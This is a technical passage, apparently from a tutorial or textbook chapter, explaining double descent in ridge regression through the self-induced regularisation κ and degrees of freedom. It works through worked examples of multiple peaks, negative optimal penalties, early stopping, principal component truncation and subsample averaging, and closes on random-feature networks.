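The leave-one-out shortcut from the previous section leads to κ in a few steps. At the ridge solution the slope of the penalised loss is zero, which means that

λŵ = average over the training samples of x_i × (training error on sample i)

where the training error is the label minus the prediction. By the shortcut, the training error on sample i is 1 − H_ii times the miss on that sample when it is left out of the fit. In a large system the H_ii are all close to their average, which we can write as df₁/n. The weights fitted without sample i don't depend on that sample, so the average of x_i times the miss is Σ(w* − w̄), where w̄ is the average fit. Therefore

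λw̄ = (1 − df₁/n) Σ(w* − w̄)

Now divide by 1 − df₁/n and define κ = λ/(1 − df₁/n). Along each principal direction of the inputs, the average fit is

w̄_j = w*_j × η_j/(η_j + κ)

This is what ridge regression with penalty κ would give if the training set were infinite. The H_ii add up to the sum of the shrinkage factors, and for the average fit these are η_j/(η_j + κ), so

df₁ = trace[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹] = sum of η_j/(η_j + κ)

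λ = κ(1 − df₁/n)

The second equation determines κ from λ, n and Σ. Statisticians call df₁ the degrees of freedom. Each direction with η_j far above κ adds nearly 1 to df₁, and each with η_j far below κ adds almost nothing, so df₁ is roughly the number of directions the model learns.

Because df₁ is positive, κ is larger than λ whenever λ > 0. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, calls the extra regularisation "self-induced". With λ = 0, the equation requires either κ = 0 or df₁ = n. If d < n, df₁ can't reach n, so κ is zero. If d > n, κ takes the positive value at which df₁ = n, because n samples can't determine more than n directions.

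For isotropic inputs with unit variance, df₁ = d/(1 + κ), and the equation for κ is quadratic:

| λ | κ at γ = 1/2 | κ at γ = 1 | κ at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.105 | 1.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.35 |

A decay of 0.01 has an effective strength of 0.02 when there are two samples per parameter and about 0.1 at the threshold. Bach notes that κ at the threshold is about √λ for small λ.

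We can estimate κ from the training inputs alone, without knowing Σ, as approximately 1/trace[(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹]. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that the test error is about (κ/λ)² times the average squared training error, which is another form of generalised cross-validation. At γ = 1 and λ = 0.2, (κ/λ)² is 7.8.

### Test error for any covariance

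With κ known, the expected test error, noise included, is

(κ² w*ᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²w* + σ²)/(1 − df₂/n)

where df₂ = trace[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²], the sum of the squared shrinkage factors. The first term in the numerator is the squared bias of the average fit, the sum of η_j(w*_j)²κ²/(η_j + κ)². The denominator accounts for the scatter of individual fits around the average. Its effect is to multiply everything the average fit gets wrong, both the label noise and the signal that it has not learned.

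Consider isotropic inputs with n = d, r² = 1, σ² = 0.2 and λ = 0.2. The equation for κ becomes κ²/(1 + κ) = 0.2, which gives κ ≈ 0.558. Then df₂/n is 1/(1.558)² ≈ 0.412 and the squared bias is about 0.128, so the test error is 0.328/0.588 ≈ 0.558. Subtracting σ² leaves an excess risk of 0.36, as in the previous section's table. (The test error equals κ here because, for isotropic inputs and the best λ, it is always r²κ/γ.)

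The formula also shows where an infinite peak can occur. Every shrinkage factor lies between 0 and 1, so squaring makes it smaller unless it is exactly 1. If κ is positive, then

df₂ < df₁ ≤ n

and the denominator is positive. Cheng and Montanari (2024), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, point out this inequality. For κ to be zero, λ must be zero and d can't exceed n. If Σ is invertible, df₂ then equals d, and the denominator is 1 − d/n. It vanishes only when λ = 0 and n = d, whatever the correlations between the features.

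For positive κ there is also a ceiling on the amplification. No shrinkage factor exceeds η₁/(η₁ + κ), where η₁ is the largest input variance, so df₂ is at most n times that factor. This gives

1/(1 − df₂/n) ≤ 1 + η₁/κ ≤ 1 + η₁/λ

The formula can be accurate in systems of ordinary size. Cheng and Montanari prove that it is accurate in relative terms, even when the test error is tiny and even with infinitely many features, under conditions on how the inputs are distributed and how their variances decay. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (Kamisoyama, Nagano and Terashi, 2026) derives the same kind of formula for ridge regression on features computed by a quantum circuit. That formula is exact only in the limit of many features and samples, but it closely matched the paper's simulated test errors for circuits of only three and five qubits, which have at most 64 and 1,024 features.

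### Several peaks

When inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, test error can peak more than once as the training set grows. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted a 30-dimensional example in which the fit without weight decay had peaks near n = 15 and n = 30, while ridge regression with the best λ at each n had none.

We can reproduce the pattern with the formula. Let 15 directions have input variance 1 and the other 15 have variance 0.001. Each true weight has a square of 1/15, and σ² = 0.2, so predicting zero for every input gives a test error of 1.20.

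| Samples (n) | κ without decay | Test error without decay | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.032 | 3.40 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 1.50 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0 | infinite | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Without weight decay, df₁ equals n for every n up to 30. At 15 samples, the model reaches df₁ = 15 by learning almost all of the 15 strong directions and almost none of the weak ones. The number of samples then nearly equals the number of directions being learned, as at the ordinary threshold. Here df₂ is 14.1 out of a maximum of 15, so the denominator is 0.059 and the test error is 17 times the noise variance.

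The first peak stays finite because the weak directions act as a small ridge on the strong ones. In Atanasov and colleagues' approximation, the strength of this ridge is the sum of the weak variances divided by n, or 15 × 0.001/15 = 0.001. The first peak in the table, 3.40, is close to the test error of 3.28 (an excess risk of 3.08) for isotropic inputs at the threshold with λ = 0.001 in the previous section.

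With 20 samples, κ has dropped to about the size of the weak variances, so the model only partly learns each weak direction. Shrinkage factors well below 1 lower df₂ more than df₁, and the error falls. By 30 samples, no direction is shrunk any more and the denominator reaches zero. The first peak is clear only if the two groups of variances are far apart. If the weak variance is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the noise is amplified by a factor of 6.0 at 15 samples and 5.6 at 22, so the error hardly dips between the peaks.

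Atanasov and colleagues give an example with no label noise. The inputs have variance 1 in 10 directions, 0.01 in 100 directions and 0.00001 in 10,000 directions, and the true weights are larger in the lower-variance groups. The test error rises and falls several times as samples are added. While the model is learning one group, the signal in the lower-variance groups, which it cannot yet learn, has the same effect as label noise.

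Test error can have no peak at all when the spectrum is smooth. Suppose there are infinitely many features, with variances that fall off as 1/j^α for some α above 1. Without decay, κ shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α as samples are added. The ratio df₂/df₁ settles at 1 − 1/α, and since df₁ = n, the noise multiplier 1/(1 − df₂/n) is α. For α = 2, the label noise is doubled at every sample size. The multiplier stays finite because there are always more features than samples, but it doesn't fall toward 1 as n grows. With a positive λ it does, because κ levels off near λ and df₂/n goes to zero.

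### Does tuned decay always prevent the rise?

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for isotropic inputs, the test error with the best λ never rises with more data. They conjectured that this also holds for Gaussian inputs with any covariance, provided that the true relationship is linear and the noise level is the same for every input. Their proof doesn't extend to this case because it relies on a single λ being best for every direction.

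For large systems, the κ formula shows that the lowest test error achievable with λ ≥ 0 can't rise as the number of samples n grows. At a fixed κ, the numerator of the test error doesn't depend on n, and the denominator 1 − df₂/n grows with n, so the error falls. The values of κ that correspond to λ ≥ 0 are those with df₁ ≤ n, so adding samples keeps every value that was already allowed and may add smaller ones.

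Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, prove this result rigorously by a less direct route. They show that ridge regression is equivalent to averaging many fits without weight decay, each to a random subsample of the data. The subsample size plays the role of κ, and when it is fixed, a larger data set never makes the averaged fit worse. Their theorem covers inputs with general covariance, Gaussian or not, and both linear and nonlinear relationships between inputs and outputs.

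Their theorem describes the limit in which n and d grow together with a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. The conjecture is about every finite n and d, where adding one sample changes the expected error by a small amount that the limiting formula may not capture. No proof or counterexample for finite n seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the conjecture is settled only in that limit.

The monotonicity depends on good tuning. With a fixed λ, κ changes as samples are added, and the argument fails. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) proves that the error of optimally tuned ridge is monotone and that the error of badly tuned ridge need not be. The first result also covers test data distributed differently from the training data. In experiments on MNIST images of handwritten digits, the error of tuned ridge regression fell steadily as the training set grew from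 25 to 200 images, under several kinds of shift between training and test data.

Even if tuned ridge never gets worse with more data, another method may do better. Other methods replace ridge's factor s/(s + λ) with a different function of the eigenvalue s. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) proves that, in large systems, no other continuous function of s does better than tuned ridge if the squared true weights are, on average, the same size at every level of input variance. If they aren't, no λ reaches the best achievable error. The example in the table above satisfies the condition because its true weights all have the same size.

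### A counterexample with uneven noise

Nakkiran and colleagues also found a case in which extra data raise the test error even with the best λ for each n. It has two features and uneven noise:

- In 98% of samples, the input is (1, 0) and the label is exactly 1.
- In the other 2%, the input is (0, 1) and the label is +20 or −20, with equal probability.

The best weights are (1, 0). Even with these weights the test error is 0.02 × 400 = 8, because nobody can predict the sign of the noisy labels.

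With one training sample, ridge regression multiplies its label by c = 1/(1 + λ) to get the corresponding weight and leaves the other weight at zero. The expected excess risk is

0.9604(1 − c)² + 0.16c² + 0.0196

The first term is the error from shrinking the clean weight, and the second is the error from fitting a noisy label. The third covers the training sets that contain only a noisy sample and so contain no information about the clean weight. The best λ is 1/6, and the test error is just below 8.157. With two samples, the best λ is about 0.32, and the test error is just above 8.179.

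The second sample does harm because it adds almost no information but raises the chance of at least one noisy label from 2% to about 4%. One clean sample already determines the clean weight, since its label has no error. Stronger decay limits the damage from a noisy label, but the same λ applies to both weights, so it also shrinks the clean weight in the 96% of training sets that contain no noise. If each weight had its own λ, we could leave the clean weight alone and hold the noisy one at zero.

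The increase is only 0.02 on a test error of 8, or about 14% of the excess risk. Uneven noise alone isn't enough to cause it in large systems, because Patil and Du's theorem allows the noise to depend on the inputs. But the theorem requires each input vector to be a mixture of many independent random numbers, while in the counterexample every sample has exactly one nonzero input and there are at most two samples.

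### When the best λ is zero or negative

Many weak features can shrink the weights too much even before we add any weight decay. Suppose there are 100 samples and 10 strong features with variance 1, which carry all of the signal (r² = 1, σ² = 0.2). With these features alone, the best λ is γσ²/r² = 0.02. Then suppose we add a million weak features, each with variance 0.00005 and a true weight of zero.

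To see what the weak features do, write the ridge solution in its other form,

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y

In the weak features' contribution to XXᵀ, each diagonal entry is a sum of a million small squares and is close to 1,000,000 × 0.00005 = 50. The off-diagonal entries are only about 0.05 in size, because the products have random signs and mostly cancel. The weak features therefore add almost exactly 50 times the identity matrix, which is what a ridge penalty with nλ = 50 would add. Even when λ is zero, the strong features are fitted with an effective ridge of 0.5, which is 25 times the best value.

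So the best λ is about 0.02 − 0.5 = −0.48. The full formula gives −0.45, because the weak features also pick up a little noise. Without weight decay, the fit keeps about 65% of each strong weight and has an excess risk of 0.136. With λ = −0.45, it keeps about 95%, and the excess risk drops to 0.025.

The seminar slides *High-Dimensional Regression* (2024) point out that when λ is negative, we can't define the fit as the minimum of the penalised loss, since the loss goes to minus infinity as the weights grow. But the formula with XXᵀ still works as long as −λ is smaller than the smallest positive eigenvalue of S. That eigenvalue is about 0.49 in the example and close to zero at the interpolation threshold, where almost no negative λ satisfies this condition.

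*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* derives the same correction for noise features in general. In the scaling used here, the best λ is γσ²/r² minus the ridge that the noise features supply, where γ counts only the real features. The best λ is therefore zero when the two are equal. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) uses this as a method, deliberately adding many pure-noise features and tuning their variance instead of λ. With enough of them, the fit without weight decay performs as well as optimally tuned ridge regression on the strong features alone. In the example, this would take a variance of 0.000002 per weak feature.

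Kobak and colleagues reported in 2020 that a positive ridge penalty sometimes does not improve on the minimum-norm fit on real data with far more features than samples. They attributed this to the many low-variance directions, and showed that the best penalty can be negative when the high-variance directions predict the label well. Tsigler and Bartlett reached a similar conclusion from error bounds that don't require n and d to grow in proportion.

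Wu and Xu's *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) gives conditions for the sign of the best λ in large systems. Past the threshold, the best λ is negative if the signal is strong compared with the noise and the large true weights lie along the directions of large input variance. If the large weights lie along the low-variance directions, the best λ is positive. Below the threshold, it is never negative. The best λ can also be negative in classification. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) constructs an example with Gaussian data, infinitely many features and no wrong labels, in which a few features have large variance and the variances of the rest fall off slowly.

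A negative λ is riskier to tune than a positive one because it makes the factor s/(s + λ) larger than 1. With λ = −0.45, a direction with s = 1.5 is multiplied by 1.4, and one with s = 0.5 by 10. The tenfold increase does little harm in the example because fresh inputs hardly vary along those directions, but the factor grows without limit as λ approaches −0.49. *A Ridge Too Far* (2025) also finds that the bias from a negative λ is largest along the weak directions.

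### Two dips as the decay varies

When the data and model are fixed and only λ varies, the error has a single minimum for isotropic inputs. *Regularization-wise double descent* (Yilmaz and Heckel, 2022) shows that it can have two when the features are unequal.

They study models with many more samples than parameters, where S is close to Σ. Each feature then adds its own term to the excess risk:

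(η_j²σ²/n + η_j(w*_j)²λ²)/(η_j + λ)²

Each term is a U-shaped curve in λ with its minimum at λ = σ²/(n(w*_j)²), which depends on the feature's true weight but not on the feature's variance. The total is the sum of these curves, so it can have more than one dip if their minima are far apart.

Their example has two features. One has standard deviation 1 and a true weight of 1.5, and the other has standard deviation 0.15 and a true weight of 10. Taking σ²/n = 2 for illustration, the first feature's contribution to the excess risk is lowest at λ = 0.89 and the second's at λ = 0.02. As λ decreases from very large values, the total excess risk falls from 4.5 to 3.19 at λ ≈ 0.7. It then rises to 3.29 at λ = 0.2, because the first feature's weight has started to fit noise while the second's is still almost completely shrunk. It falls again to 2.98 at λ = 0.02 and rises to 4 at λ = 0.

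Yilmaz and Heckel remove the double dip by giving each feature its own λ, which lines up the two lowest points. In the example, this cuts the excess risk to 2.12, well below either dip. But the best λ for each feature depends on the feature's true weight, which is unknown, so in practice we would have to estimate or tune λ. Yilmaz and Heckel also found that two-layer networks can have the same double dip, and that using a larger λ for the second layer than for the first removes it.

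The two dips resemble the curve of test error against model size, but they arise because different features need different amounts of decay. They appear with far more samples than parameters, and they don't involve the interpolation threshold or near-zero eigenvalues of S.

Decay can also move a peak instead of removing it. For isotropic regression with a fixed λ, the noise multiplier is largest at d/n = 1 + λ, slightly past the threshold. In 2023, Sonthalia, Li and Gu found a larger shift in models that learn to remove noise from inputs lying along a line in a high-dimensional space. With ridge regularisation, the test error of their model peaks where there are more samples than parameters, and changing λ moves the peak. With weak decay, the error also peaks as parameters are added. Stronger decay removes that peak, although the length of the fitted weight vector still peaks. Because the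 noise in this problem is in the inputs, label noise along near-zero eigenvalues does not fully explain these results.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the raw number of parameters, the horizontal axis of the double-descent curve, is a poor measure of complexity. They attribute the second descent to a change, partway along the axis, in how the experimenter adds parameters. In linear regression, for example, adding a feature below the threshold gives the model another direction to fit, while adding one past it only changes which of the many exact fits has the smallest norm.

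Curth and colleagues replaced the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. For a model whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, this is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. For least squares below the threshold, it equals d at the training inputs but can be very different at fresh inputs. They computed it for decision trees, boosting (which adds up many small trees) and linear regression on random features. In all three cases, the effective number did not increase after the way of adding parameters changed. When they plotted test error against the effective number at fresh inputs, the double-descent shape disappeared.

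For linear regression, we can work out what this does. If the label noise has variance σ², a prediction that weights the labels by some vector has noise variance σ² times the squared length of that vector. The effective number at fresh inputs is therefore the variance from label noise multiplied by n/σ². In terms of κ it is

df₂/(1 − df₂/n)

With 100 samples, isotropic inputs, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the minimum-norm fit gives:

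| Raw parameters (d) | Effective parameters at fresh inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 900 | 1.80 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 110 | 1,000 | 2.09 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 33 | 0.82 |

Past the threshold, adding raw parameters lowers the effective number of parameters, so the second descent goes back down the effective-parameter axis. Weight decay also lowers the effective number. At d = 100, λ = 0.01 reduces it from infinity to about 450, and λ = 0.2 reduces it to 70.

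The effective number of parameters is a useful correction to the idea that more parameters always mean a more flexible model. But for linear regression it is nearly circular as an explanation of the peak, because it is the noise variance in different units. Test error plotted against it will therefore be high on the right. We still need the small eigenvalues of S to explain why the effective number grows so large when d is near n, and the λ added to each of them to explain why weight decay lowers it.

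The effective number of parameters also doesn't determine the test error. Models with 50 and 200 raw parameters both have 100 effective ones, but their excess risks are 0.20 and 0.70, because the larger model has a bias that the smaller one lacks. Plotted against the effective number, the double-descent curve folds into two branches, one for each side of the threshold, which have the same error from noise but different bias.

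The length of the fitted weight vector is another alternative to the raw count, and *The φ Curve* (2025) uses such norms to measure a model's capacity. In the isotropic example, both the squared length and the risk diverge at the threshold, so plotting risk against squared length also folds the curve into two branches. At a squared length of 2.8, the excess risk is 1.80 below the threshold and about 1.99 above it.

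## Early stopping and other ways to remove the peak

If the peak comes from dividing label noise by near-zero eigenvalues, any method that avoids this division should remove the peak, even if it doesn't penalize the weights. How well each method works should also depend on what it does to the small eigenvalues.

Several of these methods, like weight decay, multiply the undecayed fit along each direction by a factor f that depends only on the eigenvalue s. Such a rule is a spectral filter. Along direction i it leaves a bias of −(1 − f)w*_i and a noise variance of

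σ²f²/(n s)

This stays bounded as s goes to zero if f shrinks at least as fast as √s. Weight decay's factor shrinks in proportion to s, which is faster than √s.

### Stopping before the flat directions are learned

The slow progress of gradient descent along flat directions, a nuisance for training speed, is useful here. The remaining distance along direction i shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηs_i per step, so after k steps from zero the weights have covered a share 1 − (1 − ηs_i)^k of the way. For a small learning rate this is close to

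1 − exp(−s_i t)

where t = ηk is the training time. A direction with eigenvalue 1 is 99% learned at t = 4.6, and one with eigenvalue 0.001 only at t = 4,600.

The noise variance along a direction is therefore σ²/n times (1 − exp(−st))²/s. This factor is largest where 2st = exp(st) − 1, which gives st ≈ 1.26 and a maximum of about 0.41t. Stopping at any finite time therefore limits the amplification of label noise, as weight decay does with its maximum of 1/(4λ). The two methods agree more closely for very flat directions, where the noise factor is about st² for early stopping and s/λ² for weight decay. These are equal when λ = 1/t.

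In the two-sample example, with a labelling mistake of 0.1, the exact fit has a squared weight error of 2. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 needs about 9,700 steps to cover 99% of the distance to the exact fit along the flat direction. After 250 steps (t = 100), it has covered the full distance along the steep direction and 11% along the flat one. Stopping then gives weights of about (0.89, 1.16) and a squared error of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for weight decay with λ = 0.01.

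In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, has an expected squared weight error at time t at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. This holds for any training inputs, any true weights and any t. The proof compares the factors by which the two methods scale each direction. Early stopping never has more bias, because exp(−x) is at most 1/(1 + x) for x ≥ 0. Its factor is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. For test error with correlated inputs, they prove the bound only on average over true weights that point in random directions.

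Ridge regression has a finite expected error at the threshold for every positive λ, so by this bound gradient flow also has a finite expected error there for every finite t. That error can still be large, depending on how long training runs.

### Error against training time

Advani and Saxe calculated the test error of a linear model trained for a limited time by averaging the two error terms over the Marchenko–Pastur law. They plotted it against n/d at five training times, from 5 to 1,000, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. This is the ratio in the running example (r² = 1, σ² = 0.2), and at n = d their unit of time is the same as the one used here. The curves show a clear spike near n = d. Their formula gives these excess risks at the threshold:

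| Training time t | Early stopping | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 4.09 | 3.08 |

Near the threshold, the excess risk keeps growing with training, roughly as √t at long times, because the directions still being learned get flatter and rarer. With half or twice as many samples as parameters, the spectrum has a gap above zero, and the risk has practically settled by t = 100, at 0.70 and 0.20 respectively.

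Advani and Saxe compared early stopping at the best time with ridge regression at the best penalty. The errors were within 3% of each other at every ratio of n to d they plotted, and the gap was largest near n = d. By their formula, the best stopping time at the threshold is about t = 3, which gives an excess risk of 0.367, compared with 0.358 for ridge. With Gaussian noise and Gaussian true weights, no method can beat the best ridge penalty on average, so early stopping is close to optimal.

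The small gap arises because the directions disagree about when to stop. Each one reaches ridge's best shrinkage factor at

t = ln(1 + s r²/(γσ²))/s

At the threshold in the example, the best stopping time is t = 5 for the flattest directions, 1.8 for s = 1 and 0.8 for s = 4. Any single stopping time is therefore a compromise, and it is worst where the eigenvalues are most spread out. Ali and colleagues describe stopping at time t as equivalent to ridge regression with a separate λ of s/(exp(st) − 1) for each direction. This λ is about 1/t along the flattest directions and almost zero along the steep ones, whereas for isotropic inputs the best λ is the same for all directions.

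Ali and colleagues prove that best-tuned early stopping has at most 1.22 times the risk of best-tuned ridge regression, averaged over random true weights. In their simulation with 500 samples, 1,000 parameters, and equal signal and noise, the risk of early stopping was 1.0036 times that of ridge.

### Cutting off the small eigenvalues

Principal component regression is a cruder filter that keeps only the eigenvectors of S with the largest eigenvalues. It fits the weights along them by ordinary least squares and sets the weights along the others to zero. The factor f is 1 for eigenvalues above a cutoff c and 0 for those below it, so the noise factor can't exceed 1/c. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with a cutoff on the singular values of X was a version of this method.

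For isotropic inputs, keeping a direction adds σ²/(n s) to the test error through noise, while dropping it adds r²/d on average through lost signal. Keeping it is therefore better if s is above γσ²/r², which is also the best λ for ridge regression. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, prove that this cutoff is optimal in large systems, including for correlated inputs if the true weights have no preferred direction.

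At the threshold in the running example, dropping the flattest 1% of directions lowers the excess risk from infinity to about 8, and dropping 9% lowers it to 0.89. The best cutoff, 0.2, drops 28% and gives 0.47. This is worse than ridge's 0.36 because truncation completely discards directions with eigenvalues just below the cutoff, which still hold useful information.

Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, analyse inputs generated by a few strong hidden factors plus noise in every direction, and show that principal component regression prevents the peak. In their formula, the variance contains an integral of 1/s over the eigenvalues s above the cutoff. If the model keeps no more components than there are hidden factors, this integral is zero, so the small eigenvalues add nothing to the variance. But Gedon and colleagues also note that keeping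 many components raises the variance. Green and Romanov find that double descent remains when the model keeps a large fixed share of the components, and that keeping a smaller share weakens or removes the peak. The absence of a peak therefore depends on the cutoff. Huang, Hogg and Villar likewise claim only that this kind of reduction avoids the divergence for some models of the data.

To remove the peak, truncation must also remove small eigenvalues of S, not of the true covariance Σ. Xu and Hsu (2019), in *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression*, assume that Σ is known and keep the p directions in which fresh inputs vary most. The error still diverges as p approaches n, even with noiseless labels, because the regression on the remaining features has nearly as many parameters as samples. Its sample Hessian has near-zero eigenvalues, and the signal in the discarded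 features acts as label noise.

### Reconstructing ocean temperatures from a few sensors

*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, July 2026) tests the explanation on a problem outside machine learning, with fixed matrices instead of random ones. Engineers often describe a large system, such as the temperature of the ocean surface, as a combination of a few typical patterns called modes, and estimate the strength of each mode from a few sensors. This is a linear regression in which the sensors are the samples and the modes are the parameters. The study used 1,727 weekly temperature maps of 44,219 points each, and its regressions had 100 modes and up to 200 sensors.

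They tried all sixteen combinations of four choices: carefully placed or random sensors, full maps or maps rebuilt from the 100 modes alone, noisy or exact measurements, and plain least squares or a regularised fit. In their description, a spike needs a "pathological signal" and an "amplifier". The first is anything the 100 modes can't represent, either measurement noise or temperature patterns left out of the model. The second is a small eigenvalue in the matrix the fit inverts. With exact measurements of maps built only from the 100 modes, plain least squares with at least 100 sensors reconstructed the maps perfectly. Regularisation removed the spike in every combination that had one.

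Random sensors provide the sharpest test because the error should spike at different sensor counts depending on whether small eigenvalues or the parameter count causes it. The first tiny eigenvalue, about 10⁻⁸, appeared at the 24th sensor, far below the threshold of 100, and the typical reconstruction error jumped to about ten times the natural variation in the data. The cause was one sensor placed where the 100 modes hardly vary. At 100 sensors the smallest eigenvalue fell to 10⁻¹⁰ and the error exceeded a hundred times the natural variation. With carefully placed sensors, the only tiny eigenvalue, about 10⁻⁷, and the only error spike both occurred near 100 sensors. With regularisation, the error from random sensors soon fell below half the natural variation and then decreased slowly, without any spike.

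The regularised fit was a form of ridge regression with a separate penalty for each mode, weaker for modes that had varied more in past data. Klishin and colleagues varied the overall strength of these penalties. When the penalties were too weak, the peak returned and became steeper as they were weakened further, and when they were too strong, there was no peak but the error was higher everywhere. Klishin and colleagues concluded that the order of magnitude of the strength matters more than its exact value.

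Klishin and colleagues' two other remedies are to use more sensors than modes or fewer, which moves the problem away from the threshold. Using more sensors raises the small eigenvalues. Using fewer can also help, since with plain least squares and 100 modes, the error had a local minimum at about 80 carefully placed sensors. A common convention in the field sets the number of sensors equal to the number of modes so that the matrix is just invertible, but Klishin and colleagues suggest that this may be statistically the worst choice. Using fewer sensors did not help in their second problem, a wave equation solved step by step from a few sampled points, because the larger error at each step builds up over time.

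### Averaging over subsamples

Discarding samples avoids the peak but loses information. At n = d in the running example, the best minimum-norm fit to a subset uses 55% of the samples and has an excess risk of 0.69. Averaging many such fits, each to a different random subset, recovers much of the lost information.

Patil and Du's equivalence between subsampling and ridge regression gives the best subset size. For isotropic inputs, a subset of k samples, with k below d, has an effective ridge of d/k − 1. At the threshold, the best penalty has κ = 0.558, which corresponds to k = 0.64d. A single fit to 64% of the samples has an excess risk of 0.72. Averaging ten such fits lowers it to 0.39, and averaging very many lowers it to 0.358, the same as the best ridge fit to all the data. Each fit is past its own threshold, so the positive eigenvalues of its subset's sample covariance stay above about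 0.06. Averaging then cancels much of the remaining noise and fills in directions that individual subsets miss.

The subset size needs tuning just as λ does, since subsets of nearly d samples would put every fit at the peak. Patil, Du and Kuchibhotla (2022) choose the subset size by cross-validation in *Bagging in overparameterized learning*, and show that this can remove the double or multiple descents in the large-system risk.

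Averaging models reduces the peak only if their errors from label noise differ. At n = d, linear models trained to convergence on the same samples from different starting weights all reach the same solution, so they have the same amplified label noise and averaging them changes nothing.

### Noise added to the inputs

Adding random noise of variance τ² to the inputs has, on average, the same effect as weight decay with λ = τ². In the example, the best λ of 0.2 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.45, nearly half that of the inputs.

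Adding noise to the inputs removes the peak only if training draws fresh noise on every pass or uses many noisy copies of each sample, because the λ added to the Hessian comes from averaging over the noise. If the noise is drawn once and kept, the peak remains. For Gaussian inputs at n = d, the noisy data still form a square Gaussian matrix, and the Hessian's typical smallest eigenvalue is only 1 + τ² times the original.

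### Bias and tuning

The table below compares the three filters at the threshold in the running example. The last column shows the excess risk when the filter is ten times too weak, meaning that λ or the cutoff is ten times too small or training runs ten times too long.

| Filter | Best setting | Excess risk | Ten times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | λ = 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Early stopping | t ≈ 3 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
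| Truncation | c = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Weight decay, early stopping and truncation all remove the peak, but they lose different amounts of the true weight in each direction. At its best setting, weight decay loses 17% of the true weight along a direction with eigenvalue 1, and early stopping loses 5%. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1, weight decay loses 67% and early stopping 74%. Truncation loses none of the true weight at eigenvalue 1 and all of it at eigenvalue 0.1.

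Whether ridge regression or truncation does better depends on where the signal lies. Green and Romanov prove their formulas for general covariances and compare the methods on several kinds of data. For isotropic inputs, ridge always does better. When a single high-variance direction carries all of the signal, truncation does better once that variance is large enough. Truncation also does better when many features are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. Even where the best λ for ridge is zero, keeping only as many components as there are factors still lowers the error. If the signal lies along low-variance directions, truncation can discard it, and ridge does somewhat better in their time-series example.

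Choosing the number of components by eye is risky. A common rule keeps only those whose eigenvalues stand out from the rest, assuming the others are noise. Green and Romanov warn that even if each of the other components is almost unrelated to the signal, together they can carry enough of it that dropping them all makes predictions worse.

Early stopping takes less computation to tune, since a single training run passes through every value of t and we can use held-out data to choose when to stop. But its result depends on the starting weights. Weight decay gradually erases them, while early stopping leaves most of the starting weight along the flat directions, where training hasn't yet replaced it. By Advani and Saxe's approximation, starting from random weights as large as the true ones raises the lowest excess risk at n = d from 0.36 to 0.54. With many more samples than parameters, the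 effect nearly disappears because training replaces the starting weights before it has to stop.

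## Random features and neural networks

In linear regression, the Hessian depends only on the training inputs, and weight decay adds λ to each of its eigenvalues. Both facts also hold for a neural network whose first layer is frozen at random values. When every layer trains, the Hessian changes as the weights move, and in many modern networks weight decay is not equivalent to a ridge penalty.

### Regression on random features

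A two-layer network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each result, and adds up the outputs with a second set of weights. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If we draw the first layer at random and train only the second, the network becomes a linear regression on d random features

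z_j = ReLU(θ_j·x/√p)

where x now holds p raw inputs and θ_j is a random vector of length √p. The features take the place of the inputs in the data matrix X, and everything derived for a fixed training set goes through unchanged, including the limit that weight decay puts on the noise. The threshold is still at d = n, whatever the number of raw inputs.

It is less obvious that the Hessian has near-zero eigenvalues there, because all d features are functions of the same p inputs. Advani and Saxe checked this in simulations with 1,000 samples, 100 raw inputs and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 features. One hundred eigenvalues lay far from zero, and the rest followed a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law. A gap separated the smallest eigenvalues from zero at 500 features but not at 1,000. At 2,000 features, half of the eigenvalues were exactly zero, and a gap separated them from the others.

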